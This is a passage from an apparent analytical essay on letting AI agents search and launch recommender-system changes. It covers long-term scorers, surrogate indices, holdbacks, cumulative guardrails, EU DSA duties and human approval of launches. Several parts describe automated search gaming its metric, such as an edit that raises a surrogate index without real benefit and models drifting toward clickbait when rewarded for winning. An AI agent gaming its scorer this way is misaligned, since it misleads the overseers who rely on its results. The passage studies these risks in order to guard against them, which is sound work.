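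El and Zou's models changed because training rewarded them for winning. The proposer in an ordinary program search usually keeps the same weights throughout, which is reassuring. Any reluctance it has to write clickbait or promote abuse will remain in the last round, although prompts full of successful clickbait may weaken it. Automation also makes it easy to search for feeds that keep engagement steady and improve something else, as the alternative rankings may have done on X. But the search will be directed toward such feeds only if the score or a guardrail metric includes that other improvement.

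A company could test the inference directly by running two searches from the same seed program, one scored by engagement alone and the other by both engagement and users' later judgements of what they saw. It would then randomly assign new users to the two winning programs and ask them a few months later which service they would keep.

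## Choosing a scorer for a service people use

Logs don't record whether a service has left someone better off, so a company that cares about this needs proxy measures. Five decisions largely determine what a live search will do: what the service is for, which long-term outcome would show that it works, which quick measure predicts that outcome, what must not get worse, and which code the search may edit. The order matters because a team that starts from whatever is in its logs can easily end up treating clicks as the service's purpose.

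Imagine a recipe video app meant to help people cook at home. The long-term outcome might be the share of users who say, six months later, that they cooked from the app in the past week. Subscription renewals are easier to count, but people also renew because they forget to cancel. A quick measure might be how many users save a recipe and open its step-by-step view on a later day. Watch time would be a worse choice, since people can watch for hours without cooking anything. Complaints and use after midnight must not go up. The company might let the search edit the ranking model but not the notifications.

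Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, point out that platforms can "maximise" a metric at four different levels. For the recipe app, these might be:

| Level | Typical period | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Each time the app opens | Predicted chance that the user saves the recipe |
| Launch test | 1–2 weeks | Change in saved recipes that users reopen |
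| Team goal | 6–12 months | Gap in reported cooking between users with and without the new features |
| Company goal | Ongoing | Number of people who cook from the app each week |

A live search can easily run on the ranking formula and the launch test alone. The longer comparisons show whether the launch test is a good scorer.

### Predicting a long-term outcome from a short test

A *surrogate index* predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method. Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the short-term measures and X what the company knew about each person beforehand. The company uses older data, in which Y is already known, to fit the average outcome for each combination:

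μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

It then runs a short experiment and compares the predictions:

estimated effect = average μ with the change − average μ without it.

In a California job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had waited and used the full nine years of data. Without this method, the experiment would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to be as precise.

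*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign people at random. The change must affect Y only through the measures in S. The relation between S and Y must be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

A program search can undermine the last two. Suppose the recipe app's old data show that people who open the step-by-step view usually go on to cook. A search scored by the index might find an edit that opens this view automatically, which would raise the index without getting anyone to cook more. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar warning from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. If engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60, a team can raise the 7-day number by sending a notification every seven days, but that number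 will then no longer predict 60-day engagement as it did before.

The index can also fail when nobody games it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that affects loyal and wavering subscribers differently. Suppose 80% of subscribers almost never leave, and the change raises their engagement by 5%. The other 20% become 2% less engaged, and the share of them who stay falls from 60% to 57%. If both groups started with the same engagement, average engagement rises by 3.6% while overall retention falls by 0.6 percentage points.

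Sigerson and colleagues found that platforms often do as well with a simpler scorer, the short-term version of the outcome itself. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, though some of that agreement may come from changes that had no effect at either date. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), however, a policy trained on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. After the first month, a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimates as 18 months of real revenue.

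### When the short test gets the sign wrong

Most of the workshop's participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. But they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and a search that edits a recommender's reward makes exactly this kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues collect several examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
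|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than without the change |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | After one month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than without the change |
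| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users rose 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

A search that evaluated the two ranking changes after three or four weeks would probably have kept Facebook's clickbait and dropped YouTube's improvement.

Small effects on retention are also hard to detect early. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of the final effect. A change that will eventually drive away 0.1% of daily users would show up in that test as a loss of only 0.015%, which few companies could detect.

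Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for a company that can run only a few. A team running a live search could do such an experiment on a sample of the winners, including some that gained very little. If the team follows up only the most impressive winners, it won't learn how the quick measure behaves for the rest.

### Google's advertising study

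*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports the best-known long experiment of this kind, which measured how Google's users learn to ignore or notice search ads. Showing more ads changes revenue immediately, so simply comparing revenue mixes this effect with any change in users' habits. To separate the two, the researchers showed two groups different numbers of ads for a long period, then showed both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned.

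*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the study, explains why showing more ads can earn less money. The extra ads are worse on average, so people gradually look at and click on ads less. Google halved the number of ads on mobile devices because of this work.

A short test can miss a slow loss of revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, but clicks per ad slowly fall by 8%, with half of that fall in the first two months. After two weeks, clicks per ad have fallen by only 1.2%, and revenue is still up by 3.7%. In the end, revenue is 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its old level, a loss of 3.4%. A search scored on two weeks of revenue would add the ads, and its next round would start from the page with more ads.

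In this example the company loses money too, so it has a reason to fix the scorer. But a change that permanently raised revenue and left users worse off would pass the same long test, so whoever designs the scorer has to choose the long-term outcome before working on the statistics.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A *holdback group* is a set of randomly chosen users who don't receive new features for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect of all the launches since the group began. This comparison suits an automated search because the combined effect includes effects too small to detect in any one test.

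The holdback group can be fairly small. If a measure's standard deviation across users equals its mean, a holdback of one million users gives a margin of error of about 0.2% when the comparison group is much larger. In the earlier example, fifty launches together lowered satisfaction by 2.5%. That loss would be easy to detect if everyone in the holdback answered the survey. If only 1% answered, the margin would be about 2%, and the loss would be just large enough to detect.

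Holdbacks deny some people real improvements and require engineers to keep old code running. If the total effect is bad, the comparison doesn't show which of the fifty launches caused it. The recommender may also train on data from both groups, so the old version gradually learns from behaviour the new one produced. Like the chronological-feed experiments, a holdback can also miss changes in what publishers make.

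One sensible arrangement for the recipe app is to keep 1% of users on the version from before the search and start a new holdback with different people every six months. The older group shows the total effect, and the newer one helps show when a problem began.

### What surveys, quality ratings and controls add

Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence on other signals from an earlier workshop, which had 18 participants and represented seven large platforms. They think these signals have much unrealised potential. The public evidence is best for *quality scores*, which rate an item regardless of who sees it. These scores can come from human raters or from a classifier trained on their ratings. Most platforms already give them substantial weight, and participants believed that many of them raise long-run retention. An item's appeal to people who usually disagree is a useful clue to its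 quality.

Quality scores often conflict with predicted engagement, especially on politics and health, so a search scored by engagement alone will tend to reduce the weight of quality scores in the ranking formula. This is a good reason to lock that part of the formula.

*Item-level surveys* ask a random sample of users about one item, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms used them. Since few people answer, a model has to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can help across billions of recommendations. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

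Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and on five-point scales nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out.

Surveys about the whole service are closer to what a company wants to know, but ranking changes rarely change the results. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on their general well-being. Even large changes in ranking usually move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000.

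*User controls*, such as a "not interested" button, record a deliberate choice, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. After Facebook trained a model on this kind of negative feedback and used it in ranking, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Some people also use these buttons to bury posts they oppose, so several platforms cap the buttons' influence.

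How much use a service loses depends on how much engagement ranking the company gives up. The mostly chronological feeds tested in 2020 cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Adding a quality score to an engagement ranking reduces use far less, as in the YouTube example, and the loss may be temporary. The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested also had small effects on use.

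For a program search, it seems best for the ranking formula to use predicted survey answers and the scorer to use real ones from a fresh sample, so that the predictor's errors don't count as improvements. Real answers are too scarce to grade every candidate, so the company could reserve them for the few that score highest on the quick measure.

### Simulated users

A language model can comment on recommendations immediately and in any quantity. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments to guide a search that rewrites a product or film recommender. The comments come from simulated users, each built from a real person's history and three traits: how active the person is, how closely they follow popular taste, and how varied their interests are. Each simulated user reads a list of recommendations and criticises it, for example for offering expensive electronics to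 someone who wants cheap accessories. The system summarises many of these complaints and gives the summary to the proposer.

A second tool examines the recommender's internals, for instance to check whether it represents nearly all products the same way. The system can rewrite this tool during the search, such as by adding a measure of variety to it if the simulated users complain of repetition.

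Kim and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed. The scores below measure how high the recommender ranked the next item that a real person chose, among 99 random others:

| Feedback to the proposer | CDs | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.361 | 0.251 |
| Score and simulated critiques | 0.375 | 0.257 |
| Full system | 0.387 | 0.260 |

The critiques raised accuracy by about 4% on CDs and 3% on electronics. A misleading critique can waste proposals, but it can't make a bad program win, because the score still comes from real choices. Having simulated people write critiques is therefore much safer than having them grade the candidates.

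The claim that users would be more satisfied is weaker because it rests on other simulated users. These had different personas from the ones used in the search, and they preferred the evolved recommenders. But language models played both groups, which may share preferences that people don't have. One of the measures also counts it as a success when a simulated user views more pages before leaving, so it has the same weakness as engagement measures for real users.

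The simulated users also resemble the people they are based on only slightly. When they had to pick which of 20 items a person had actually chosen, they were right 35% of the time on CDs and 22% on electronics, compared with 29% and 22% for a simple recommender. Between 11% and 16% of the interests they mentioned had no support in the person's history. A simulated user doesn't stay up too late or lose interest over three months, so it can't be used to measure the long-term outcomes that a company most needs to know about. Kim and colleagues leave tests on real users to future work.

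### Editing the model or editing the reward

If a search may edit only the ranking model, people still choose the reward that the model predicts. Wang and colleagues explain that prediction error can't be used to compare different rewards, so a search that may also edit the reward needs a separate measure of success.

| The search may edit | What can go wrong | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The model only | It pursues a flawed reward more accurately | Compare long-term results with a holdback |
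| The numbers in the reward | One signal gradually crowds out the rest | Set a permitted range for each weight |
| The formula and its signals | A new signal rises for the wrong reasons | Have a person approve each new signal before live use |

A search can cause harm even when its reward is locked. Suppose the reward counts minutes watched, and a teenager with an eating disorder watches diet videos for hours. A better model will find those videos more reliably, even though nobody has changed the goal.

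Locking the reward also has a drawback, because a company that knows its reward is poor may need a new one more than it needs a better model. Still, a new service should probably start by letting the agent change only the model. Once a holdback has shown that the existing reward agrees with the long-term outcome, the company can use that reward as a baseline for judging new ones. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether an agent's formula is an improvement or only easier to satisfy.

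### A hundred useless changes a week

Suppose agents test 100 changes a week on live users and none of the changes has any effect. A two-sided test at the 95% level will show a significant gain for about 2.5 of them and a significant loss for another 2.5. If the company launches every change that shows a gain, in a year it will add about 130 useless changes to its code and record them as improvements.

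If five of the 100 really help, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, a typical week produces four real winners and 2.4 false ones, so 37% of the launches do nothing. If each winner also has to pass a second test on new users, about 3.2 real improvements and 0.06 false ones remain, so fewer than 2% of launches are false.

The second round needs only six or seven extra tests a week, but it misses one in five real improvements. The company should use the second test, not the first, to estimate the size of each gain.

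False gains also distort what the search learns. If one group happens to get a few more active people, both the quick measure and the long-term outcome will be higher there. Sigerson and colleagues warn that across many tests this can make the two measures look strongly related even if none of the changes had any effect. An agent that reads a journal of such tests could conclude that raising the quick measure raises the long-term outcome. The company can avoid this by splitting each test's users into two random halves and taking the quick measure from one half and the long-term outcome from the other. Chance differences in one half are independent of those in the other, so only real effects produce a relation.

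### Twenty changes within the limit

A guardrail metric can fail even when every launch obeys it. Suppose a rule lets complaints about harmful content rise by up to 1% per change, a limit like the one in YouTube's prompt. If 20 successive changes each raise complaints by 0.9%, the total is

1.009²⁰ = 1.196,

a rise of about 20%. After 50 changes it is 57%.

A stricter limit on each change only slows this down. With a limit of 0.1%, it takes 200 changes of 0.09% to reach the same 20%, and a search that runs 100 experiments a week might make that many fairly soon. The rises also won't cancel out as random errors would. If harmful content increases the score, the search will favour candidates that raise it by close to the limit.

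The remedy is to limit the total increase since a fixed date. For example, the company might require that complaints never rise more than 2% above their January level. Once complaints reach that limit, the search has to launch a change that lowers them before it can launch another that raises them.

Comparing users directly with a holdback is a better way to enforce this than adding up the measured effects of single launches. If each measurement has a margin of error of 0.3%, the sum of 20 has a margin of about 1.3%. A direct comparison has a margin of 0.3% if the holdback is the same size as the test groups, and it includes any interactions between the changes. It also shows whether complaints rose because of the launches or because of something in the news.

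An average change of 1% across all users can hide a 10% change for a tenth of them, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The company should therefore set separate cumulative limits for groups it has reason to worry about, such as minors and the people who see the most harmful content.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the *main parameters* of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If an agent adds an important signal to the reward, or makes a minor one dominant, the company has to update the text, which is hard if nobody there can say in a sentence what the signal measures.

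Other duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, at least once a year and before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it.

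The DSA doesn't specify how to count a long series of small changes. One edit worth 0.05% is unlikely to have a critical impact, but a hundred such edits might. A careful company would start a new risk assessment every year and whenever the difference from its holdback passes a set threshold.

The right to a feed without profiling will protect few people if they have to look for it. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to switch the option on, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left it on when it was the default.

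The European Commission's case against TikTok bears directly on engagement scores. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 6, 2026), the Commission objected that the more a user interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The alleged breaches concern both risk assessment under Article 34 and mitigation under Article 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

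The Society for Computers & Law reports in *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* that the Commission found TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. A search scored by watch time could easily produce the same result, because ignoring such a request raises the score whenever the person keeps watching. The Commission suggests relying more on stated preferences, testing the algorithm regularly, and switching off viewing time as a signal, which would remove one of the most common parts of a recommender's reward.

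These findings are preliminary, and TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", as Cybernews reports in *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

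The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, including its infinite scroll, in February 2026, and on its protection of minors in July. That month it also called on Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (*UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*).

The United States has no federal law with equivalent duties for recommenders, so states and families have sued companies instead. The Meta document about hidden likes became public through a lawsuit Massachusetts brought in 2023. American companies have less to disclose in advance, but a court may later read everything they wrote down. That could include an agent's experiment journal, with its stated reason for every change.

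### When a person should approve each launch

Agents can propose code and test it on old data in almost any setting. Letting them choose what live users see, with no person approving each launch, is harder to justify. It seems wrong for services used mainly by children, and for feeds about self-harm, eating disorders, elections or medical treatment. A few people can suffer serious harm in these settings before any average metric changes, and stopping the test won't undo it.

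A company should also leave the decision to people when it has no long experiment showing that its quick measure works for that kind of change, or when the effects of a change can outlast the test, as when users of X kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced. The risk is lower for the recipe app, where a week of bad recommendations leads to some disappointing meals. An agent there could reasonably launch changes to the model within a cumulative limit.

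Defenders of automation can reply that human teams already optimise the same metrics, and with less documentation. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, while 100 a week comes to 5,200 a year. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes how platforms came to rank by engagement, with no agent involved, because their own experiments showed that it keeps users coming back. An engineer may also launch a change for reasons nobody writes down, while YouTube's agents record every configuration and its results.

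Much of this is right. Every remedy above would improve a human team's work too, and it would be odd to impose a cumulative limit only on agents. An agent's launches may also be easier to audit than a human team's.

But human teams don't always document less than agents do. Much of the public evidence about Facebook's ranking comes from memos in which its own researchers described harm and argued about the cause. A journal of edits and metrics omits effects that nobody measured, whereas an employee who finds a change distasteful can say so before there is any data. A language model's explanation of its edit may also be wrong about why the edit worked. Somebody still has to look at what each change does to people's feeds, so it is reasonable to limit the agents to as many launches as reviewers can examine properly.
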